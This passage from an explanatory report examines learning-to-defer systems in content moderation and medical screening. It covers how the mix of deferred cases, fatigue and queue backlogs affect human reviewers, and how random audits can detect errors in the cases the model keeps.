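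The researchers call this analysis exploratory and do not treat it as proof of the test-taker's effect. A stronger reason for caution is that the pattern would appear even if people ignored their previous answers. Suppose people in the mostly smooth group judged every image independently, with the accuracies in the table above. Long runs would consist mostly of "smooth" answers, so a switch after a long run would usually be to "non-smooth". Only about 20% of "non-smooth" answers in that group were correct, because few of the galaxies were non-smooth. After short runs, more of the switches would be back to "smooth", and about 98% of "smooth" answers were correct.

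On these assumptions, about 64% of switches would be right after a single answer, 43% after a run of five and 27% after a run of ten. In the balanced group, about 75% would be right regardless of run length. The analysis of switches therefore adds little to the basic finding. A better test would compare how often people gave the rare answer to the same image after short and long runs. They would give it more often after long runs if the test-taker's effect were at work, but equally often after both if they only had a general expectation of an even mix.

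Either way, the accuracy figures contradict the fixed-human assumption. People's accuracy on smooth galaxies ranged from 62% to 79% depending on what else was in the set, so a system that learned q(x) from one mix would misestimate the same people's accuracy on another.

### What a platform could do about it

The researchers suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. It would probably raise overall accuracy, because people who expect an even mix ignore useful information. Someone who called every galaxy smooth in the mostly smooth set would have got 90% right, compared with the 65% that people achieved.

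But telling people the true mix would also bring back the prevalence effect. Under the standard signal detection model, a person who had the same sensitivity as that group, knew the true mix and tried to make as few errors as possible would get about 91% of all the images right. However, they would get only about 19% of the rare class right, compared with 86% for the actual participants. If the rare class is a credible threat among hundreds of harmless jokes, a platform should prefer moderators who expect too many threats. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, it should tell moderators the true mix.

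A platform could also change the mix by adding cases it has already decided. Many airports do something similar, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Their software projects pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which makes threats more common and lets screeners learn how well they are doing.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce missed targets, including making people slow down or work in pairs. The only one that worked was a burst of trials with many targets and feedback, placed between longer stretches with few targets, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

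If 20 of the 200 deferred comments in a moderation queue were toxic, the platform would have to add 160 known toxic comments to reach an even mix. At 30 seconds each, moderators would spend 80 more minutes reading, and they would see much more abuse. A short practice block would take less time. Wolfe found that 80 images with feedback changed how readily people reported melanoma in the next block, and that the delay between the blocks made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. A platform could use similar practice to make moderators report violations more or less readily, but it would need comments with reliable labels.

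The researchers also propose building the effect into the deferral method, so that the person's estimated accuracy depends on the mix as well as on the case. This solution is more complete but harder, because the deferral rule determines the mix, the mix changes people's accuracy, and their accuracy determines which rule is best. A designer could start with the usual rule, estimate accuracy under the mix it produces, fit a new rule, and repeat until the rule and the accuracy estimates stop changing, though this isn't guaranteed to happen.

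Such a method would also need records of the same people judging similar cases in several mixes, and most platforms have records from only one. The galaxy experiment offers three mixes, but only for one task and for people who had never done it before. Until such data exist, a platform can at least compare the class mix of its deferred cases with the mix in the records on which it trained the rule. When the two differ widely, it can test moderators on a few comments with known labels.

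## Workload, fatigue and delay among the people who review deferred cases

Deferral changes both the number and the difficulty of the comments a moderator reviews. If the model decides the easier 800 comments in a queue of 1,000, the moderator may spend all day on sarcasm, old feuds and borderline threats, which could be exhausting. But with far fewer comments to read, the moderator might be able to give each one more thought.

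### Harder cases, or more time for each

Software may soon report some normal chest X-rays without a person. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that this could leave radiologists with a disproportionate number of complex or subtle cases, making them more tired and more likely to make errors. It adds that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less sure of what normal looks like. Its suggestions include giving radiologists more breaks and randomly assigning them normal X-rays. *Radiologist burnout* argues similarly that the many normal scans in a screening session help radiologists recalibrate. These are plausible predictions rather than measurements.

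*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) cites studies of government offices where automated decision-making took the easy assignments and left staff with difficult, more fragmented work. It also concludes that when automation frees people's attention, they are poor at shifting it to harder tasks.

How hard the remaining work is depends on how many cases the software takes. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, 29% of the X-rays were normal, and AI could pick out about half of them. Removing those would cut the reporting work by 15%, and about 17% of the remaining X-rays would still be normal.

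When a model takes over the easier cases, reviewers' workload can fall by less than their number of cases, because the remaining cases take longer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. At those speeds, 100 examinations take about 85 minutes. If radiologists stopped reading those tagged normal, the remaining 43 would take about 48 minutes, so removing 57% of the cases would save only 43% of the time. A clinic that cut its radiologists' hours by 57% would give them about 31% more work than they had time for.

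Reviewers can therefore give more attention to each case when there are fewer cases only if their employer leaves them enough time. The number of TikTok moderators in the European Union has fallen by 41% since October 2024, so those who remain may not have more time for each case. Even if staffing stays the same, the time saved can be small. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* found that replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in Norway with AI would halve the screen-reading but have only a low to moderate effect on total workload, because reading is quick and radiologists have many other duties.

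People may not spend the time that AI saves them on hard cases. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists for chest radiographs* followed 11 radiologists for four months, who saw AI results in some months but not in others. With the AI results, they read normal X-rays faster, but their reading time for abnormal ones did not change significantly. The study did not test deferral, because the radiologists still read every X-ray.

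The German screening study also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and radiologists would have recalled 15.0% fewer women for further tests. This calculation uses decisions by radiologists who also read the normal examinations, so it relies on the fixed-human assumption. Agarwal and colleagues tested that assumption more directly in a fact-checking experiment and found no change in people's accuracy.

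A run of mostly ordinary cases can affect people too. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a British trial, describes the work as repetitive and often not intellectually challenging, with specialists reading batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms without a break, at about two women a minute. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined four years of records from seven readers, covering more than 170,000 cases. Readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten (p = 0.004). At two cases a minute, that change happened within ten minutes. The comparison does not show which decisions were better, nor whether removing the easy cases would relieve the monotony or make the work more tiring.

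### Allowing for fatigue

Some engineers have begun to design deferral rules for people who tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

during warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²

afterwards: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n₂)))

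Here n is the number of cases the person has already decided in the session, n₁ is the number at which accuracy peaks, n₂ is the number at which about half of the fall in accuracy has happened, and k sets how steep that fall is.

Suppose a moderator's accuracy starts at 85%, peaks at 90% after two comments and then falls towards 60%, with n₂ = 10 and k = 0.5. The comments are all of one kind, which the model gets right 80% of the time.

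| Comment in the session | Moderator's accuracy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85.0% | Moderator |
| 3rd | 90.0% | Moderator |
| 6th | 87.7% | Moderator |
| 9th | 81.9% | Moderator |
| 10th | 78.7% | Model |

The model should take the tenth comment but not the first, because by then the moderator's accuracy has fallen below 80%. These numbers are invented, and accuracy falls faster here than in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, where half of the decline takes 25 to 100 human decisions. Their accuracy curve also allows no recovery within a session. Once the model takes the tenth comment, the moderator's count of decisions stays at nine, so the model also takes every later comment of this kind.

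Choosing who should decide a comment takes more than comparing the moderator's accuracy on it with the model's, because each decision tires the moderator. On the ninth comment, the moderator is about two points more accurate than the model, but deciding it will lower the moderator's accuracy on the next comment by about three points. If the next comment is one that the model gets right only half of the time, the model should decide the ninth so that the moderator is less tired for the tenth.

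Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects later ones and some total must stay within limits. Their system, FALCON, bases each choice on the image and the number of cases the person has already decided. It receives a point for every correct decision, whether the model or the person makes it. The designers also set a range for the person's share of cases, such as 55% to 65% when the model should decide about 40%. FALCON learns by trial and error on simulated sessions, with a penalty for deferring that grows while the person's share is above the range and a penalty for not deferring that grows while it is below.

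The experiments compare FALCON with four methods that treat a person's accuracy as constant. Two are standard learning-to-defer methods, one that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together and one that trains them separately. The other two, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, adapt to a new person from a few examples of that person's decisions. Each score below is accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

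| Images | FALCON | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in 100 classes | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's advantage varied with how the simulated person tired. On the everyday objects, it led by 2.5 points when the person stayed accurate throughout, 4.6 points with normal fatigue and 4.2 points with rapid fatigue. It was not retrained for any of these patterns.

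All the people in these tests were simulated. For one test, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to the colon images. FALCON again did best. In the simulations, every image was equally difficult and equally tiring, so the results can't show whether a run of hard cases is more tiring than a run of mixed ones.

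### Noticing that a person has changed

The number of cases someone has reviewed is a crude guide to how alert they are, because people also lose concentration for other reasons and recover after lunch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly identified fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. It also cites an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts differed more from the final versions as the day went on. The drafts improved somewhat after midday, but less so towards the end of the week.

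This method extends the usual deferral rule by letting the person's accuracy change over time. The system defers a case x if the person's current chance of being right, q(x), is at least the model's chance, p(x), which stays constant. Tracking the person's accuracy is useful only if it crosses the model's at some point, because otherwise the same party should decide the case all day.

Mou and colleagues built two versions. One has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so it can learn that a person usually does worse after, say, 30 images. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. After each deferred case, the network receives a signal for whether the person was right. When the model keeps a case, there is no new signal, so the network reuses the last one.

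They tested both on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the recorded sessions of three real annotators. Each figure is the team's accuracy.

| Method | Annotator who collapsed late | Annotator with a temporary lapse | Annotator with a mild decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
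| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without signals about the person | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from training the network on the same curves used in the test, which let it predict each decline from the position alone. Signals about the person's answers added at most 0.36 points. They helped more when a person departed from those curves, but even during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy they added only 0.58 points for the first annotator.

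The gains for typical people would probably be smaller. Only 18 of the 2,571 annotators in the dataset lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and the three in the table came from those 18. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three annotators' actual answers instead of simulating them, the recurrent network beat the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This test used real human decisions, but the annotators had made them before the system existed and could not react to it.

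The method also did better with simulated experts in two other tasks. On tweets labelled for hate speech, it gained 0.9 to 1.4 points. On chest X-rays, it raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.79 to 0.84 in one group and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another. The simulated X-ray experts followed the trainees' weekly pattern, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated the swings to make differences between the methods clearer, and they call this a stress test.

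A moderation platform would need a way to tell whether recent decisions were right, such as having a second reviewer check a sample of them. If the system stopped deferring to a tired moderator, it would stop learning about that moderator and could miss a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check whether the moderator has recovered. They also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor individual workers.

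### When deferred cases have to wait

Comments also queue if moderators cannot keep up. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard condition from queueing theory:

load = (cases per hour × share deferred) ÷ (number of reviewers × reviews per reviewer per hour)

The load is the number of cases deferred per hour divided by the number reviewers can handle per hour. It must stay below 1, or the queue grows without limit. Suppose 1,000 comments arrive each hour, the model defers 20% of them, and two moderators can each review 120 an hour. The load is 200 ÷ 240, or 0.83. With random arrivals and review times, a deferred comment waits just over a minute on average. If the model defers 22%, the average wait is about two and a half minutes, and at 23.5% it is nearly 12 minutes. If a news event brings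 1,500 comments an hour and the model still defers 20%, moderators receive 300 an hour, and the backlog grows by 60 every hour until the model defers less than 16%.

Careful review also causes more delay when there is a backlog. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this in a model of people checking drafts written by AI, where time spent scrutinising one draft holds up every other task. A moderator who spends an extra minute on a comment delays nobody if the queue is empty, but delays 50 comments by a minute each if 50 are waiting. Moderators under this pressure may hurry, though the paper does not test whether people do.

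In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study how a platform chooses which posts to send to human reviewers. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. According to the paper, platforms typically set two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. The system removes posts above the higher one, keeps posts below the lower one and sends the rest to people. These thresholds ignore the backlog and how serious a mistake would be.

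In their model, the platform makes a provisional decision on every post, and reviewers can reverse it later. A wrong decision does damage for as long as it stands. A post enters the review queue if

β × expected damage per period × number of periods the post attracts views ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β = 1 ÷ √(number of types × longest viewing time). Suppose half of the text posts are harmful and 95% of the videos are, and every wrong decision costs 1 per period. The best provisional decision on a text post has an expected cost of 0.5 per period. For a video, which the platform would remove, it is 0.05. If both attract views for 100 periods, β is 0.071 and the left side of the rule is about 3.5 for text and 0.35 for video. A text post therefore enters the queue if no more than three are waiting, and a video enters only if none is. When reviewers are free, they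 take the type with the longest queue, after allowing for how long each type takes to review.

Lykouris and Weng measure a rule by how much its average loss exceeds that of an ideal allocation of review time. If posts attracted views for 100 times as long, this extra loss could grow a hundredfold in the worst case under a fixed threshold, while the guaranteed upper limit on it under their rule would grow about tenfold.

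The queue also affects what the model learns, because reviewers' decisions become its training data. In one example, the text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach the videos. The model learns nothing about videos and leaves them all up, though 95% are harmful. They propose giving priority to one post at a time whose label would help the model. They tested their rules in simulations and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

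Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the same assumption about experts who review a language model's answers. They derive a threshold that depends directly on the backlog:

defer if the model's chance of being right < 1 − (cost of a review + cost of the added waiting) ÷ cost of a wrong answer

The experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. The table applies the formula to the last question in a run.

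| Questions already waiting | Cost of the added waiting | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 18% |
| 8 | – | Cannot defer, because the queue is full |

If the model has a 50% chance of being right, it should defer when two questions are waiting but answer when four are. The expert would certainly be right in both cases, but with four waiting, the review and delay add up to a loss of 0.65, while the model's answer has an expected loss of 0.50. A fixed threshold of 52% would send experts too many questions when they are busy and too few when they are idle. Earlier in a run the thresholds can only be lower, because a deferral may also delay later questions.

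The model's accuracy is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from the questions that experts review. The system therefore uses a pessimistic estimate until it has enough evidence, so that it does not stop deferring too early. Saketos and colleagues tested this method by replaying language models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. When experts were slow, it generally did much better than rules that ignore the queue. Considering the queue brought no benefit when experts finished every review immediately.

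### Comparison with adaptive automation

These systems use triggers from adaptive automation. A count of cases amounts to a model of the operator, a record of correct answers measures performance, and a growing backlog resembles a critical event. None of the systems uses physiological signals.

| System | What it responds to | What it assumes about people | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
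| Zhang and colleagues | Cases decided in the session | They tire along a similar curve and do not recover until the next session | Simulated people, with one curve from real radiologists |
| Mou and colleagues | Position in the session and recent correct answers | Their accuracy depends on time, not on the case | Simulated people, and recorded answers from three real annotators |
| Lykouris and Weng | Posts waiting | They are always right | Proofs and simulations |
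| Saketos and colleagues | Questions waiting | They are always right | Proofs and simulations |
| Classic adaptive automation | Workload, performance, outside events or physical state | Their attention depends on what they are doing | Real people, mostly in simulators |

Adaptive automation is supposed to improve the person's condition, for example by returning a task to someone who has stopped paying attention. The two fatigue-aware systems only adjust to the person's fatigue and don't try to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum share of human cases partly to keep people engaged, but this doesn't ensure that people judge those cases carefully.

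Thresholds that change with the backlog may come closer to the older aim of keeping workload steady. When few comments are waiting, the threshold rises and moderators receive some ordinary comments as well as difficult ones, much like the mixed list radiologists have proposed. But they would get this variety only in quiet periods.

When moderators are tired or the backlog is long, the systems defer only the comments on which the model is least likely to be right. Those are often hard for people too, so moderators get fewer but harder comments. A platform could avoid this only by letting the model decide those comments or by holding them until the moderator has rested.

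## Who notices errors in the cases the model keeps?

Moderators read the comments the model defers, and nobody routinely reads the rest. In the worked example of 1,000 comments, moderators make 30 mistakes on the 200 deferred comments, and the model makes 32 on the 800 it keeps. A colleague might catch some of the moderators' mistakes, but the model's are usually found only if a user complains.

Operators who only watch automation tend to lose touch with the work, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Deferral may avoid this problem on the deferred comments, because a moderator reads and decides each one. But no person reviews the comments the model keeps, so the problem may shift to those.

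*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes simulations in which controllers, pilots and automation shared the work of managing air traffic. When the pilots' own solutions or the automatic ones failed, pilots turned to the controllers, who knew little about the aircraft and usually could not help. A moderator who receives an appeal against one of the model's removals also starts with no knowledge of the case, but has time to read the thread.

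### Would people watching the model catch more?

Perhaps little is lost when no person checks these cases, because people who monitor reliable automation also miss its errors, as in a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues. Seeing a model's output can also lead people to follow its mistakes, as Jabbour and colleagues found with clinicians who saw misleading scores. But students in experiments by Bailey and colleagues noticed most of the faults that the automation missed.

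Suppose a moderator spent ten seconds on each of the 800 kept comments and corrected a third of the model's 32 mistakes. The team would gain about 11 correct decisions, but the checking would take two hours and 13 minutes, longer than the hour and 40 minutes that the deferred comments take. The gain would also vanish if the moderator wrongly overturned 11 of the model's 768 correct labels, or 1.4%. For ordinary, scattered errors, then, the team loses little by giving up this kind of monitoring.

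Sudden failures are easier to notice by looking through the model's decisions. If an update made the model label every comment with a link as spam, someone glancing through its decisions would probably notice within minutes. Moderators who see only deferred comments would have to wait for complaints.

### Correct answers arrive only for deferred cases

A platform learns whether a decision was right only if someone checks it. Under deferral, people check the cases that the model hands over, so the platform collects correct labels for those and none for the cases the model keeps. Because of this *selective feedback*, the platform cannot verify how accurate the model is on the kept cases. If the model's average confidence on them is 97%, the platform cannot tell whether 97% were right. Results on the deferred cases do not help, because the system chose those for being unusual.

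Selective feedback can also make an early mistake permanent. Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain type of question right, and the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 69%. The first three questions of this type go to experts, who find that the model was right each time, which happens about one time in five. A system that relies on the average so far would then estimate the model's accuracy at 100%. It would let the model answer every later question of this type and receive no more labels that could correct the estimate.

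Saketos and colleagues avoid this with their pessimistic estimate, which is the lowest accuracy that the evidence still allows. If the model has been right on all n questions that experts have reviewed, and the whole run has 50,000 questions, their formula gives

lowest plausible accuracy = e^(−13.2 ÷ n)

After three correct answers the figure is only 1.2%, so the system goes on deferring. The figure passes 69% only after 36 correct answers in a row. This protects against early luck, but the method assumes that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. While the system keeps a type of question, it gets no new labels for it and cannot detect a later decline in accuracy.

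Some tasks do not have this problem. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system predicts a quantity and may pay for an expert's forecast, but it receives the true outcome in every round. Tomorrow's temperature, for example, becomes known no matter who predicted it. In other tasks, people can discover only one kind of error. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of card fraud, where a bank can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. The bank therefore does not find out when it has declined an honest purchase.

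In content moderation, users notice some of the model's errors. They report harmful comments that it left up and complain when it wrongly removes their own, but these reports and complaints are not a random sample of its errors. Members of a forum where everyone enjoys a certain kind of abuse will not report it, and many people whose comments are removed will not bother to complain.

### How a boundary goes stale

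A threshold or rule that worked when a platform adopted it can stop working when the comments change. Suppose users start to use an ordinary word as an insult. The model learned from older comments, so it labels 40 of the new insults "acceptable" with high confidence and keeps them. If it would have got those 40 comments right before the change, its accuracy on kept cases falls from 96% to 91%. The team now gets 898 of the 1,000 comments right, two fewer than people would alone, assuming people understand the new insult.

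The deferred queue would not reveal this, because moderators would receive the same 200 comments, take the same time and still get 85% right. Methods that adapt to changes in people would not help either. Mou and colleagues, for instance, track a person's accuracy over time but assume that the task stays the same.

A model may stay confident when its inputs change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image models on satellite and aerial photographs, then added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise at five levels of severity. On clean images, confidence helped identify which answers were right. As the damage increased, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of answers shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models withholding them lowered accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the models were still confident enough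 to keep nearly all the images but got only about 15% right.

Averaged over 15 of the models, 9.9% of test images were greatly altered by the damage and led to confident errors. A confidence threshold is supposed to send such errors to people, but it sends none of these because the models are confident in their answers.

Recalibrating the models did not solve the problem. The usual method adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on clean data. For models trained on satellite and aerial images, it left an average gap of about 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy under moderately heavy cloud. Another type of classifier roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. Lehmann and colleagues suggest judging instead how far an input lies from the training data, though they did not test whether this improves decisions. In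 *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe a system that selects predictions of heat stress in the Columbia River for review, with an optional check for data outside the range used for calibration.

The cloud was simulated, and it is a cruder change than new slang. But a confident model can also fail on real text from an unfamiliar source, as Lai and colleagues' toxicity model did on Reddit after being trained on Wikipedia.

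Written rules become outdated too, partly because users misspell banned words to get past the filter. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), AutoModerator does not necessarily reduce moderators' workload, because they must constantly update it and correspond with people who were wrongly banned. With conditional delegation, the model can change as well. If a forum rents its model, an update may make the model worse within a region that moderators had checked, even though the rule has not changed.

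### How moderators look for errors in their rules

Moderators have asked for better ways to find such errors. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) concluded that moderators need audit tools to tune AutoModerator. They based this on interviews and on over a year of moderating on Reddit themselves.

Scale makes it hard to check automated decisions by hand. AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed, according to the Reddit figures in *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Song and colleagues interviewed five moderators who used AutoModerator. They could learn of posts that a rule missed through user reports, but they learned of a wrongly removed post only if its author complained or they searched the log. One said he did not search the log often. Two tested their rules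 by submitting posts from fake accounts.

Song and colleagues then built a tool that applies a draft rule to a forum's existing posts. Moderators supply a few examples of what they want to catch. The tool lists the caught posts that least resemble the examples, which are probably mistakes, and the missed posts that most resemble them. Ten moderators tried it on two tasks:

- Finding posts that asked how to get a computing job without a computing degree. The tool put many of the relevant posts near the top of the list.
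- Finding posts related to COVID-19. The tool did no better than sorting by date or popularity. These posts covered many subjects, and the language model behind the tool had learned from text written before the pandemic.

On the first task, seven of the ten moderators ended with rules that caught posts closer to the examples, and the change was significant for three of them. Everyone had first drafted a rule without the tool, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The COVID-19 result points to a risk for audit tools in general, since the tool could become outdated for the same reason as the rules it was meant to check. One participant also worried that focusing on the tool's suggestions would make them miss important posts.

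### How many kept cases to audit

A random sample avoids that risk, because every kept case has the same chance of selection, whatever the model or the designers expected. If the model is wrong on a share e of the kept cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no error in 299 cases is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A platform that checks about 300 kept cases and finds no error can therefore rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The table gives the sample size for other rates and the time needed to check each sample at 30 seconds a comment.

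| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check, if none is wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 minutes |
| 2% | 149 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |

These numbers hardly depend on how many cases the model keeps, so 299 cases are enough for ten thousand comments or ten million, as long as the audit finds no errors. With one error, the platform needs about 470 cases to rule out an error rate above 1%, and with two it needs about 630.

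The model in the worked example is wrong on 4% of kept comments, so an audit of 300 would find about 12 errors. After the new insult spread, an audit of the same size would find about 27, an increase that random variation would rarely obscure. An audit of 50 would find about two errors before the change and four or five after it, a difference too small to prove much. Very large failures can be detected with far fewer checks. Checking five of the heavily clouded images would almost certainly have revealed a wrong label.

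A low overall error rate can hide a serious failure. If 2% of the kept comments are toxic and the model misses half of them, its overall error rate is only 1%. A random sample of 299 would contain about six toxic comments, too few to estimate how many the model misses. The platform would also have to sample extra cases from the topics or groups where it fears such errors.

The calculation also assumes that auditors are always right. Suppose the model's true error rate is 1%, and auditors catch 95% of its errors but wrongly reject 5% of its correct labels. They would reject about 18 of 299 labels, only three of which would be real errors, and the model would appear to be wrong 5.9% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when auditors' reliability is unknown, a single label per case is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. Its remedies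 include repeated labels and expert rulings on disagreements. A second moderator could read the 18 rejected labels in nine minutes.

Measuring errors takes much less work than removing them. Random audits would have to cover half of all the kept cases to halve the model's errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) looks for policies that use a signal such as the model's confidence to choose which decisions to audit. The aim is to keep uncorrected errors below a set level with as few audits as possible, whatever order the cases arrive in. If confidence stops indicating where the errors are, as it did under heavy cloud, such a policy would presumably need many more audits.

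More auditing can sometimes reduce total human work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) analyses a system that may automate decisions only while recent audits provide enough evidence that this is safe. On one dataset, auditing 5% of the automated decisions left people reviewing 27.0% of all transactions, including the audits. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, presumably because the extra evidence allowed more automation. The total rose to 29.5% when 20% were audited and 37.6% when 30% were. On two other datasets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything.

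### Audits, mixed queues and days of full review

A platform could have moderators audit kept cases as a separate job, mix those cases into the ordinary queue without marking them, or have people review everything for a set period. The table uses a hypothetical queue of 1,000 comments a day, of which the model keeps 800.

| Remedy | Extra work | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random audit | 2.5 hours for 299 comments | The auditing studies above rest on proofs, calculations and recorded data |
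| 20 kept comments a day, mixed in unmarked | 10 minutes a day | Airports and breast screening have inserted known cases, but to test or train people, not to check a model |
| One day of full human review each month | 6 hours 40 minutes a month | Flight simulations of short returns to manual control, with conflicting results |
| A tool that suggests likely errors | Depends on use | Ten moderators; it found errors on one task out of two |

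In a separate audit, moderators know that they are checking the model, and they may see its label. People tend to move towards a prediction they have seen, as in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, so an audit that displays the label would probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Mixing kept comments into the queue without labels avoids this. It also gives moderators some ordinary comments, much as radiologists have proposed for X-rays. But most kept comments are harmless, so adding many of them could make the queue one-sided.

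If the platform audited 20 comments a day, it would reach 300 after 15 days. The effect of the new insult would appear gradually, with about nine errors in the first 100 audited comments instead of four. If the platform instead reviewed every comment on one day each month, the same change could go unnoticed for weeks.

A day of full review gives the platform people's decisions on all 800 comments that the model would have kept, which would take 40 days to collect at 20 comments a day. The platform could use these decisions to retrain the deferral rule. It can also test the fixed-human assumption on its own staff by comparing moderators' accuracy on deferred comments when they see the whole queue with their accuracy on similar comments when they see only the deferred part. Whether such days also preserve moderators' skills is unknown, because the experiments on deferral lasted a single session,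 which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.
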